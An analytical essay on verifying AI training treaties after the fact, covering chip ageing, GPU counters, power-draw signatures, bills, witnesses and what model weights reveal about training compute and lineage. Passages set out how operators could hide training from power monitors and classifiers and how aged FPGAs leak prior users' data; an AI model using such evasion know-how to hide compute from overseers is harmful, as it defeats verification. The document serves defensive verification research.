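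Other methods work on ordinary chips. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) uses SRAM, the fast memory on the processor, to test whether a chip has been used. Each SRAM cell contains two inverters that keep each other's output stable, and at power-on the cell settles to 0 or 1 depending on which inverter is slightly stronger. Ageing changes their relative strength. After only nine days of ageing, the test could keep the rates of passing used chips as new and rejecting new chips as used both below one in 10,000.

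An AI inspector would have a harder task than telling used chips from new ones. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) measured how signal timing in standard test circuits shifted over twelve months of ageing. The first month produced 31% of the year's shift in one circuit and 43% in another, where the measured shift was smaller after five months than after four. New and used chips are therefore easy to tell apart, but measurement noise could easily hide the effect of two extra months of work on a two-year-old chip.

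Wear could still help an inspector rule out particular chips. If 10,000 accelerators in a data centre show almost no ageing, they have not just finished a long training run. The inspector would still need to know whether the owner had recently installed them to replace the chips used for training.

### When ageing revealed a previous user's data

Under some conditions, ageing can show what data a chip once held. *Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rearrange by loading a new design. Amazon rents these chips to successive customers and wipes them in between.

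The method works because a route through the chip that holds a 1 ages differently from one that holds a 0. In the laboratory, Drewes and colleagues put a new FPGA in an oven at 60 °C and held 64 routes at fixed random values for 200 hours. They repeatedly compared how long rising and falling signals took to cross each route. On the longest routes, which a signal crosses in 10,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the difference shifted by 10 or 11 picoseconds, up if the route held a 1 and down if it held a 0.

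The researchers then reversed every value for another 200 hours. Routes that had held a 1 returned to their starting point in 30 to 50 hours, while those that had held a 0 took more than 200.

Amazon's chips were harder to read, but the attack still worked. The chips may have had up to four years of wear, and the shifts were at most about a fifth as large as in the laboratory. Drewes and colleagues held a random 64-bit value on one of these chips for 200 hours without taking any measurements. Then, acting as the next customer, they set every route to 0 and measured once an hour for 25 hours. The routes that had held a 1 drifted relative to the others as they recovered, which revealed the value.

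In the experiment, the most important condition for recovering a stranger's data from a wiped chip was that the data stay unchanged. Training a model on an accelerator doesn't meet that condition, because each step changes the weights, and the values passing through the multiplying circuits change far more often. Drewes and colleagues recommend changing sensitive data regularly, for instance by inverting it every hour, to reduce the imprint, and training does something similar. A few bits, such as the sign of a large weight, might stay the same for most of a run, but each restart can put that weight in a different place.

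Drewes and colleagues also had to know exactly which routes had held the secret. They could build their sensor onto those routes because FPGA users can load almost any circuit. An accelerator's circuits are permanent, so an inspector would need the manufacturer's layout and would probably depend on sensors the manufacturer had built in. The next FPGA customer also started measuring straight away, whereas an inspector might arrive after the chip had spent a year recovering and running other work.

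Physical access would give an inspector a big advantage over a cloud customer. Drewes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Zick and colleagues aged an FPGA for 922 hours at high temperature, left it switched off for several weeks, and still recovered stored data. That experiment used an external clock far more precise than anything a cloud customer could build. Other researchers have recovered data from the SRAM of recycled chips. Imprints can therefore last longer than the 25 hours in the cloud experiment.

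If anyone does find an imprint of this kind in accelerators, it may well come from inference. A finished model's weights can sit unchanged in the same memory for weeks while the chip runs the model, so the imprint would show that somebody used the model there, but not that they trained it.

### What accelerators record about themselves

Modern accelerators also record some of their own errors and operating hours. NVIDIA's GPUs keep settings and some of the chip's history, including memory faults, in a small permanent store called the InfoROM. When a row of memory cells becomes unreliable, the GPU can permanently replace it with a spare. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* gives a maximum of 512 such replacements per chip. According to NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics*, administrators can read the number of replacements even through a separate management connection.

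| What the GPU counts | How long the count lasts | What an inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Accumulates across restarts | Roughly how long the GPU's driver has been active |
| Lifetime memory errors | Indefinitely; GPUs since the 2020 Ampere generation don't support clearing it | That the chip has had faults |
| Replaced memory rows | For the life of the GPU | The same |
| Recent memory errors | Until the driver next loads | Very little about earlier work |
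| Energy used | Until the driver next reloads | Energy use since then |
| Statistics for each program | Until newer entries overwrite them, if an administrator switched them on | How long recent programs ran |

The most informative readings about past work disappear soonest. Total energy use would help an inspector estimate how hard a chip had worked, but according to NVIDIA's documentation for programmers, the figure covers only the time since the driver last reloaded. Statistics for each program would help more, but NVIDIA lets administrators switch them off or clear them, and even when they are on, new entries replace old ones.

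The record of a chip's total running time remains after training ends, but a high figure is ambiguous because the driver can be active while the chip is idle. A low figure is more useful because it limits how much computation the chip could have done. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second and has run for only 100 hours in total cannot have contributed more than 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP to any training run.

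All these counts are records, even though they are stored inside the hardware. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, writes and reports them, so an inspector has to trust that nobody has altered the firmware or the memory that holds the counts. NVIDIA might help check its own chips, but a state that designs its own accelerators would also control their firmware. Manufacturers created these counters for maintenance, and a log that could convince a hostile government would need a different design.

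### Why different work can leave the same wear

Suppose that an inspector could measure a chip's total wear perfectly. Ignoring recovery and the way ageing slows down, that total is roughly

wear = (hours of training × wear per hour of training) + (hours of inference × wear per hour of inference) + the same for any other work.

An inspector who knows only the total wear cannot work out how much of it came from training. If an hour of inference causes 80% as much wear as an hour of training, then 1,500 hours of training leave the same total as 1,875 hours of inference. Countless mixtures of the two also leave that total.

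A circuit's ageing depends on its voltage, current, temperature and how often its transistors switch, regardless of what the calculation is for. Training, inference and many scientific simulations can keep the same multiplying circuits busy at similar temperatures, so I expect equal hours of each to leave very similar wear.

The argument is weaker if the inspector can measure several kinds of wear. Two measurements give two equations, so if training and inference wear out different parts at different rates, the inspector could in principle solve for the hours spent on each. The rates probably do differ, because generating text often keeps the memory busier than the processor, whereas training works the processor harder. A simulation that needs very precise numbers may use different circuits from either.

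Training and inference also overlap. Developers now train models partly by having them generate many answers and rewarding the good ones, so a training run can include a great deal of inference. How hard inference works a chip depends on how many users the chip serves at once. An inspector would have to know how hard the owner's software worked the chips, but what software the owner ran is part of what the inspector is trying to find out.

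### Could power swings leave a signature?

The best reason to doubt the argument comes from engineering research on protecting the power grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, shows that power use goes through large, regular swings during large training runs. The accelerators use nearly their maximum power while they calculate, then drop almost to idle while they exchange results or save a checkpoint. *EasyRider* (2026) reports a drop of about 80% within milliseconds for an NVIDIA H100.

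On the cluster that Choukse and colleagues measured, the swings were mostly between 0.2 and 3 per second. At that rate, a sixty-day run would produce between 1 million and 16 million swings.

Each swing changes the current and, slightly, the temperature. The materials in a chip's package expand by different amounts as they warm up, so repeated heating and cooling strains the solder joints. A chip that spent two months training might therefore show more fatigue than one that spent the same time on steadier work.

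Engineers often estimate such fatigue with a rule in which the damage from each cycle grows with a power of the temperature change, around the square for some solders. If each training swing changes the temperature by 2 °C, and switching a server off and on changes it by 40 °C, then under a square law one large cycle does as much damage as 400 small ones. A million training swings would equal 2,500 large cycles, more than a server would go through if it were switched off every night for six years. The rule may greatly overstate the damage from swings so small that the solder returns to its original shape, but the possibility of significant damage is too serious to dismiss without measurements.

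Even if the fatigue is measurable, it may not be specific to training. The power swings worry grid operators because thousands of chips make them at the same moment, but the wear on one chip doesn't depend on whether other chips swing with it. Chips that serve users also speed up and slow down with demand, and many scientific simulations alternate between calculating and exchanging results, just as training does.

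Operators also have ordinary reasons to remove the power swings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that keeps power steady by filling the pauses with extra work, which users can turn on with a single setting. Choukse and colleagues built a similar system. Other solutions store energy outside the chip, including EasyRider's rack-level power supply and NVIDIA's power supply for its GB300 systems. These smooth the power drawn from the grid, but the chips keep cycling. Two clusters that did the same training could therefore have quite different amounts of fatigue.

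One smoothing method leaves an unusual trace. NVIDIA's GB200 can keep its power draw above a chosen minimum during pauses, and the circuitry for this wears out with use. The GPU reports the percentage of that circuitry's life that remains. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected lifetime reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. If constant use would exhaust the circuitry in exactly five years, a two-month run would use up about 3% of its life.

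This wear is the closest thing to a training-specific mark in the hardware discussed here. An inspector who found the same small loss on thousands of chips would have good reason to ask what they had been used for. But the loss shows only that somebody used the feature, and a long simulation might need it too. NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information* lists the feature only for Blackwell and newer chips, and administrators can switch it off. An operator who smooths power with software or rack-level energy storage instead could train for months with the figure still at 100%. Although the wear is physical, the percentage is another figure reported by the firmware.

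### How to test whether training wears chips differently

Cloud companies could start with chips they are about to retire. If they have kept the job histories, researchers could compare accelerators that mostly trained models with ones that mostly served users. This would be cheap, but any difference might come from cooling, age or manufacturing batch rather than the workload.

In a proper experiment, researchers would measure several hundred identical new accelerators and assign each one at random to training, inference or simulation. The groups would need the same running time, average temperature and energy use, or the test might only detect which chips had worked hardest. Only some of the training chips should use power smoothing. After several months, analysts who didn't know the assignments would measure circuit speed in different parts of each chip, memory faults and solder fatigue,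 and try to sort the chips by workload.

The next stage should be closer to a real inspection. All the chips would do several more months of mixed work, and then a new group of analysts would try to identify the ones that had been used for training, without seeing the measurements taken when the chips were new.

If the analysts' errors were independent, they could be right about each chip only 55% of the time, and a majority vote over 1,000 chips with the same history would still be right about 99.9% of the time. But chips in a real cluster share a cooling system and often a manufacturing batch, so the errors would not be independent. The researchers should therefore test the method on whole clusters that were not used to develop it, and count how often it wrongly flags a cluster that only ran inference.

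If the analysts failed at the first stage, inspectors could stop looking for a training signature in that kind of chip. If they succeeded there but then failed after the mixed work, the signature would be real, but later use would hide it too easily. Success at both stages would be a major discovery for verification, although inspectors would still have to work out when the training happened and whether it was large enough to break the treaty.

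## Which records and witnesses outlast a run?

A data centre that trains a large model buys electricity, chips and cooling equipment from companies that often keep the invoices for years. Hundreds of people may also work on the model or the building, and they can remember the run for decades. Most of the records show only how large and busy the site was, so inspectors would probably need a witness to tell them that it had trained a model.

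### Records outside the data centre

| Record | Who holds it | How long they usually keep it | Who could alter it | What it can show later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills and meter readings | The electricity company and its customer | Several years | Either of them, or a government that controls them | Energy used, often by the half-hour |
| Detailed grid measurements | The grid operator | Days to years | The grid operator or its government | Fast changes in load, if somebody measured the right line |
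| Fuel and output of on-site generators | The site's owner and the fuel supplier | Several years | The owner, though the supplier has its own sales records | Energy produced |
| Satellite and thermal images | Space agencies, imaging companies and intelligence agencies | Decades | Only whoever holds the archive | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat on particular days |
| Equipment invoices and customs data | Buyer, seller, banks and customs services | About five to ten years | Each holder, but only its own copy | How many chips arrived, and when |
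| Cloud invoices | The cloud company, its customer and their banks | About five to ten years | Each holder, but only its own copy | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long |
| Network traffic summaries | Internet and telecoms providers | Weeks to months | The provider or its government | How much data entered or left |

These periods are approximate and vary between countries and companies. Who holds a record can matter more than how long it lasts, because a government can pressure any organisation in its territory. For example, officials can tell a state-owned electricity company to change its bills.

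Trade records are harder to falsify because some of the copies are abroad. An importer may destroy its invoice for 10,000 chips, but the foreign seller, the seller's bank and the exporting country's customs service each have their own record. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests checking customs data for imports far beyond what a region's declared sites need. It also lists ways around such checks, including shell companies, older chips and chips made at home.

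Even good purchase records don't necessarily show where chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The data centres it has identified house only 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large ones.

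Satellite archives let inspectors look back at places that nobody suspected at the time, and an inspected state can't alter images that belong to someone else. The American Landsat archive goes back to 1972. The two current Landsat satellites together pass over most places every eight days and take thermal images with pixels about 100 metres across. They would pass over a site about eleven times during a 90-day run, though cloud would spoil some of the images.

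Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images promising because the heat from a large data center is difficult to mask, though an operator could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW, which is enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below 10 MW could still reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

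A cloud invoice is more precise, since it usually gives the type of chip and the hours of use, which together set an upper limit on what the customer could have computed there. But a run at the EU's threshold needs only about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $14 million, which a large AI company might easily spend on inference. A customer could also divide the work between several providers, and a state that trains in its own data centre would have no cloud invoice.

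Network providers' records are less useful, because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the building. A provider might notice a large dataset arriving or a file of weights leaving, but someone could carry either on a drive. The records would be more useful if a developer had split a run between several sites, because the sites might have exchanged unusually large amounts of data for weeks.

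An inspector could learn far more from the operator's logs than from any of these records. Scheduling software lists which program ran on which chips, monitoring systems store power readings and temperatures, and engineers' messages may explain what a run was for. But the operator is the party being inspected, and it decides which logs to keep and which to hand over.

### What an electricity bill can rule out

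Suppose an inspector obtains bills showing that a site drew a steady 100 MW for 90 days, or 216 million kilowatt-hours in total. If each accelerator needs about 1.4 kW, including cooling, the site had enough power for

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 accelerators.

Suppose also that each can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and that the software achieves 40% of this. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

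71,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is 22 times the EU's threshold and a little under half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. This figure estimates how much computation the electricity could have supported, and it depends heavily on the assumptions. With 1 kW per chip, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use for the H100, the estimate rises to 3.1 × 10^26. An inspector who wants a safe upper limit has to assume the most efficient chips and software the site could have had. A count of the chips gives a separate limit.

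Electricity bills are most useful when they are low. Under the original assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 10 million kilowatt-hours. A site that used only 2 million kilowatt-hours in the whole period very probably did not carry out such a run.

A high electricity bill doesn't show whether a site trained a model. Those 10 million kilowatt-hours are less than 5% of the 216 million, so the site could have spent four days on a run at the EU's threshold and the other 86 serving users. Its bill could be the same as if it had served users for all 90 days.

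Training needs about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text, because working backwards through the model takes twice as much as making the prediction. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) calls this a fundamental constraint on anyone trying to disguise training. But an electricity bill doesn't show how much text the site processed. Training on one billion words could use roughly the same energy as inference on three billion.

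The conversion from energy to computation is even less certain if the operator is trying to mislead the inspector. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied this problem on NVIDIA's A100 chips. They divide the total energy into three parts:

energy = (declared operations × energy for each) + (hidden operations × energy for each) + overhead.

The inspector knows the total energy used and the number of declared operations, but not how much energy each operation took. The same kind of arithmetic used between 1.1 and 2.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, partly because some numbers take less energy to multiply than others. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy than the inspector assumes and use the difference for undeclared work.

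In the worst case, the hidden operations could amount to 116% of everything the machine could have done in the declared number format, because the hidden work can use a faster, less precise format. In a test, the researchers hid 41% in a run that used the same total energy as one with no hidden work.

The worst-case figure is pessimistic in one respect, since it assumes that the hidden work consists of multiplying zeros, which trains nothing. Operations in real language-model layers took about five times as much energy. A series of further restrictions lowered the bound to 5.9%. One restriction requires the inspector to rerun the declared work and know the chips' clock speed during the original run. An inspector who arrives a year later won't know the clock speed unless someone recorded it.

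### Can power readings identify training?

Power readings can show that a site is training a model if somebody takes them often enough while the chips are working. A large run's power use swings about once a second, and these swings can show up in the power use of the whole site. A site that serves users usually has a less regular pattern.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a single meter outside the operator's control could pick out this rhythm. Their method tracks the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

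The researchers then simulated eight ways to hide a run. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each training step, which hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detection method still caught 87% of the runs disguised this way. When the researchers trained a small real model with this disguise, they needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. When the researchers averaged over a full second, detection fell to about a third, because the highs and lows largely cancelled out. A half-hourly electricity reading averages over 1,800 seconds, so analysts can't recover those highs and lows from a bill.

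Some grid operators have phasor measurement units, which take 30 or more readings a second. If a unit was close enough to a data centre and the operator archived its readings, they might show the regular swings in power draw from an old training run. This is worth testing on known runs. Other customers' power use might hide the signal, and batteries at the site could have smoothed it out.

Measurements inside the building give more detail. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98.2% accurate overall using the chips' own once-a-second readings. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them. In the last round, the simulated evader had a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy did not flag its activity. Tricks of this kind defeated the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some of them, it detected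 between 43% and 87% of those it had not been trained on. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several chips at once.

An operator could also forge the chips' readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and other work, with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the weights.

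The classifier was least reliable against a disguise that mixed inference with small updates to a limited set of added weights, catching it between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised detection to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip but instead built a detector that learned only what permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the inspector needs a recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half-hour of recordings that set the alarm level, the detector missed one form of hidden training completely.

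These results partly address MIRI's doubts about such indirect methods, but each current-probe experiment used a single chip, and the tests of the site-wide meter were simulations.

All four methods need readings taken during the run, and the operator's ordinary monitoring data may not be detailed enough, even if it was stored. For example, the cluster that Lablup studied saved readings every 30 seconds, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would use one every second. A current probe leaves no readings unless someone installed it before the run.

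Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers, probably makes the signal harder to interpret because so much of the run is inference. None of the four studies reports a separate result for reinforcement learning among its main findings.

In the closest test, Kimpson alternated training and inference on the same chip. The detector caught all 188 training periods, which lasted between five seconds and four minutes, usually doing so within about three seconds. This suggests that inspectors could still recognise the weight updates in reinforcement learning if they had a probe on the right chip.

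Developers can also generate the answers on one group of chips and update the weights on another. The first group's work would look like ordinary inference. If that group did 80% of the computation, an inspector who counted only the second group would estimate 2 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 10^25. A meter for the whole site might not detect the run at all, because the simulated method relies on a cycle that repeats roughly once a second, and several minutes of generation can separate the updates.

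### What the people involved remember

Memory may be the longest-lasting evidence of a training run because so many people share it and nobody can delete it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, 529 on Meta's list for Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's list for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres, supplied the equipment or paid the invoices.

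Different witnesses would know different things about a run. A researcher may remember the model's size and the data that went into it, and a cluster engineer may remember which chips it used and in which months. An electrician may know when a hall was full and running hot, but not what the chips were computing. Someone in purchasing might remember a delivery to an address that the government never declared.

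Witnesses don't need to remember exact numbers. If an engineer recalls about 20,000 chips working for about three months, the assumptions in the energy example give roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Even a third of that would be twice the EU's threshold. Memories may be much less reliable for a run close to the limit, or for whether a run started a week before or after a treaty took effect.

Inspectors can interview staff separately and compare their accounts. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the questions to an agreed scope, so that the employer worries less about its secrets. Employees could also read the parts of their employer's declaration that describe their own work and tell the inspectors in private whether those parts are true. Every employee's meeting with the inspectors would last the same amount of time, to protect anyone who speaks up.

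A government could send impostors to interviews or leave out the people who know most. Inspectors could check names against publications and social media, and test whether interviewees have the knowledge their jobs require. They would still need some idea of whom to interview. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that about a million people work at relevant hardware companies, and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

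The number of people involved makes a large difference to the chance that somebody talks. If n people know about a forbidden run and each independently has a probability p of reporting it, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting a run, the chance that at least one does is 94% in a group of 287 people and 18% in a group of 20. In practice, people don't decide independently. Colleagues may share a loyalty to their country or company, and if the authorities punish one person for talking, the others will probably become less willing to talk.

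Baker and colleagues warn that a government planning to break a treaty could use a small, well-vetted staff and keep them under surveillance. They add that AI may take over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who know about a run. Maintenance staff would probably still be there, but they may not know that the work was forbidden.

Rewards can make people more willing to come forward. Wasil and colleagues describe a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money received $83 million after a $415 million settlement. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) cites a sharp rise in tips to the commission.

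Those whistleblowers reported a company to their own government. Someone who reports a secret state training run may be accusing the government that controls the local police and courts, so *An International Agreement* proposes asylum as well as money. But asylum may not be enough for a person whose parents or children remain in the country, and some potential witnesses will believe their government was right to train the model.

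Foreign intelligence agencies may be able to recruit sources or intercept messages without the inspected state's cooperation. Their evidence is harder to use in public, because other states often can't check it and the agencies may not want to reveal how they got it.

Money and asylum also give people a reason to invent a story. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm an allegation independently. Bills, invoices and satellite images could help them confirm it. If a witness says that a site trained a model for three months in the spring, but its electricity bills show almost no use in those months, either the testimony or the bills are wrong.

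## What can a finished model show about how it was trained?

The weights are the one product of a training run that its owner has a strong reason to keep. A state can easily delete logs and wipe drives, but if it broke a treaty to get a model, it probably won't destroy the model. The weights from a forbidden run are therefore likely to exist for years, though perhaps not where inspectors are looking. If inspectors obtain them, they can learn how large the model is and what it can do, but they may be unable to tell how much computation was used to train it.

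### A product that fits on a portable drive

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Training it with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the Grok 4 run, would take almost five months on 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% efficiency. The run would use 500 trillion operations for every byte of the finished model. Copying the file at one gigabyte per second would take about 17 minutes.

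A trained model is portable, like a bomb's worth of plutonium, but a state can also copy it, and handling it sheds no particles. A state can train a model at one site, store it at a second and run it at a third. Inspectors may find nothing at the first site, and if they find the model at the third, they still don't know who trained it or where. The third site may not need to be a data centre because, as Shavit notes, running a model requires far less communication between chips than training it.

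### Working back from the size of the model

An inspector who has the weights can count them and apply the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's database, divides the six into two for the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four for working backwards.

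JAX's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* applies the rule to a Meta model with 70 billion weights and about 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is 63% of the EU's threshold. For a model that uses only some of its weights on each token, as Open Athena's does, N is the number of weights used per token.

The inspector can find N this way but not D. Training changes the values of the weights without adding new ones, so the file is the same size after 15 trillion tokens as after one trillion. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B are almost the same size, yet Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 3.0 × 10^24 and 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, but almost two years later Tramel's table of such models still listed its number of training tokens as undisclosed.

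Guessing D from N doesn't work well either. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that training on about 20 tokens per weight made the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Developers now often train smaller models for much longer, because small models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent models have used 20 times as many tokens per weight as Chinchilla. For a model with 70 billion weights, the two ratios imply 5.9 × 10^23 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which are on opposite sides of the EU's threshold.

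The European Commission (2025) gives a more extreme example in its guidelines on the AI Act. One model with 600 million weights took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while another with 3.8 billion took only 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model took more compute because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as the larger one. A third developer trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. Even an inspector who recovered that whole dataset would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164 if they assumed a single pass.

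Researchers have recovered the size of a dataset from weights in the much narrower case of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small, specialised dataset. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) describes a classifier that estimates how many images a developer used for fine-tuning, after learning from models for which the number is known. To build a similar classifier for frontier models, inspectors would need many large training runs with known dataset sizes, and nobody is likely to pay for those.

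### Computation that the formula misses

Even an inspector who knew N and D could estimate the compute only for the run that produced the final weights. A developer may have abandoned several large runs before it, and the weights contain no sign of them. The Commission's guidelines let developers leave failed experiments out of the total, but a treaty meant to limit all large-scale training might count them.

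The formula can miss most of the computation in reinforcement learning, because the developer generates many answers and may discard most of them. Suppose the model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best ten. Generating an answer takes two operations per weight per token, and training on one takes six. The total is 100 × 2 + 10 × 6 = 260 units, but the formula includes only the 60 units spent on training, less than a quarter. The European Commission counts discarded answers when the generated data are private. An inspector would have to get the number of discarded answers from the developer.

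The largest omission may be distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The formula could correctly estimate the student's training compute but leave out a teacher that took more than thirty times as much. If the teacher was the forbidden model, the state would look compliant to an inspector who examined only the student's weights.

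### From capability to compute

Larger runs generally produce more capable models, so inspectors could also estimate compute from performance. Epoch AI has done this for developers that publish few details. Its researchers took several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and, for each one, fitted a curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute was known. They then used the curves to estimate another model's compute from its scores, and took the median of these estimates.

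When the researchers tried this on models whose compute they already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a huge run from a small one, but not to enforce a threshold. Two models that had used less than 10^25 FLOP were estimated to have used more, including one that had used 6.3 × 10^24 and was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25.

Epoch AI did not use the method for reasoning models, which spend extra computation on each answer and so can score well without a larger training run. Most leading models now work this way. GPT-5 was an early example of a stronger model from a smaller run. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* concludes that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5 because the company focused on the later stages of training for a smaller model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain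 and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4.5 by about a year of progress at the frontier.

Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed for a given capability every year. Researchers disagree about how fast this happens:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a factor of 1.6 a year if the data and model size stay fixed.
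- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, from a study published in 2024.
- Ho and colleagues arrive at 6, but their results range from 1 to 50 depending on which models they use to measure the effect of compute.
- Epoch AI's guess in February 2026 was 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 by looking at the cheapest models to reach each level of capability.

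The differences matter a great deal for a treaty:

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | Almost 5 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 15 months to 3.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 12 months |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 7 to 10 months |

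The disagreement is partly about whether to count improvements in data, which Gundlach's figure leaves out and Epoch AI thinks may explain most of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some innovations help large runs much more than small ones. In its experiments, the modern Transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern continues at larger scales, the headline figures overstate how much a small secret run would benefit. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below any run that a treaty would cover.

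Even moderate progress in training efficiency makes the date of a run important. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP two years ago might take 10^24 today. An inspector who finds a model with that capability could be looking at the result of a forbidden run from two years ago or a permitted one from last month.

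A model's knowledge gives limited evidence of when it was trained. If it can describe events from March, somebody must have trained it on data from March or later, but that data could have come from a brief update long after the main run. Not knowing about those events doesn't show that training ended before March, because the developer may have used older data.

### Does one model descend from another?

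Tests of whether one model was built from another are much more reliable than estimates of how much compute was used to train a model. Developers often start from an existing model instead of random weights, and the starting weights leave a pattern that survives a lot of further training.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares two models of the same shape, block by block. The method multiplies together the weight matrices that take data into each block and send it out. Training gives this product a similar structure in every model of this kind, so the method subtracts that structure and compares what remains. Averaged over all the blocks, the similarity is close to 1 for a near-copy and close to 0 for an unrelated model.

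They tested this on 45 pairs of small language models, each with about 30 million weights. They made some of the models by fine-tuning an original, storing its weights less precisely or deleting up to 70% of them. Every one of these descendants scored at least 0.855, and no unrelated model scored above 0.004.

Among public models, two close descendants of Meta's Llama 2 scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored 0.336, and seven unrelated models of similar design all scored below 0.001. Rearranging a model's weights without changing its outputs can defeat simpler comparisons, but it did not change the score. A related method in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

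A match with a declared or public model would suggest to an inspector that the state had not trained its model from scratch, though it could still have done a lot of further training, as Meta did with CodeLlama. If the model matches none that the inspector knows about, somebody may have trained it from scratch in an undeclared run. But the inspector could conclude this only after comparing the model with every plausible ancestor, and the test works only when both models have the same number of layers and the same width.

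The score is the same whichever model is compared with the other, so it can't show which came first. With just seven unrelated models for comparison, Thakur and Khoury's procedure can guarantee only that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight. The gap between the scores makes a mistake look far less likely than that, but an accused government could fairly ask for a stronger guarantee.

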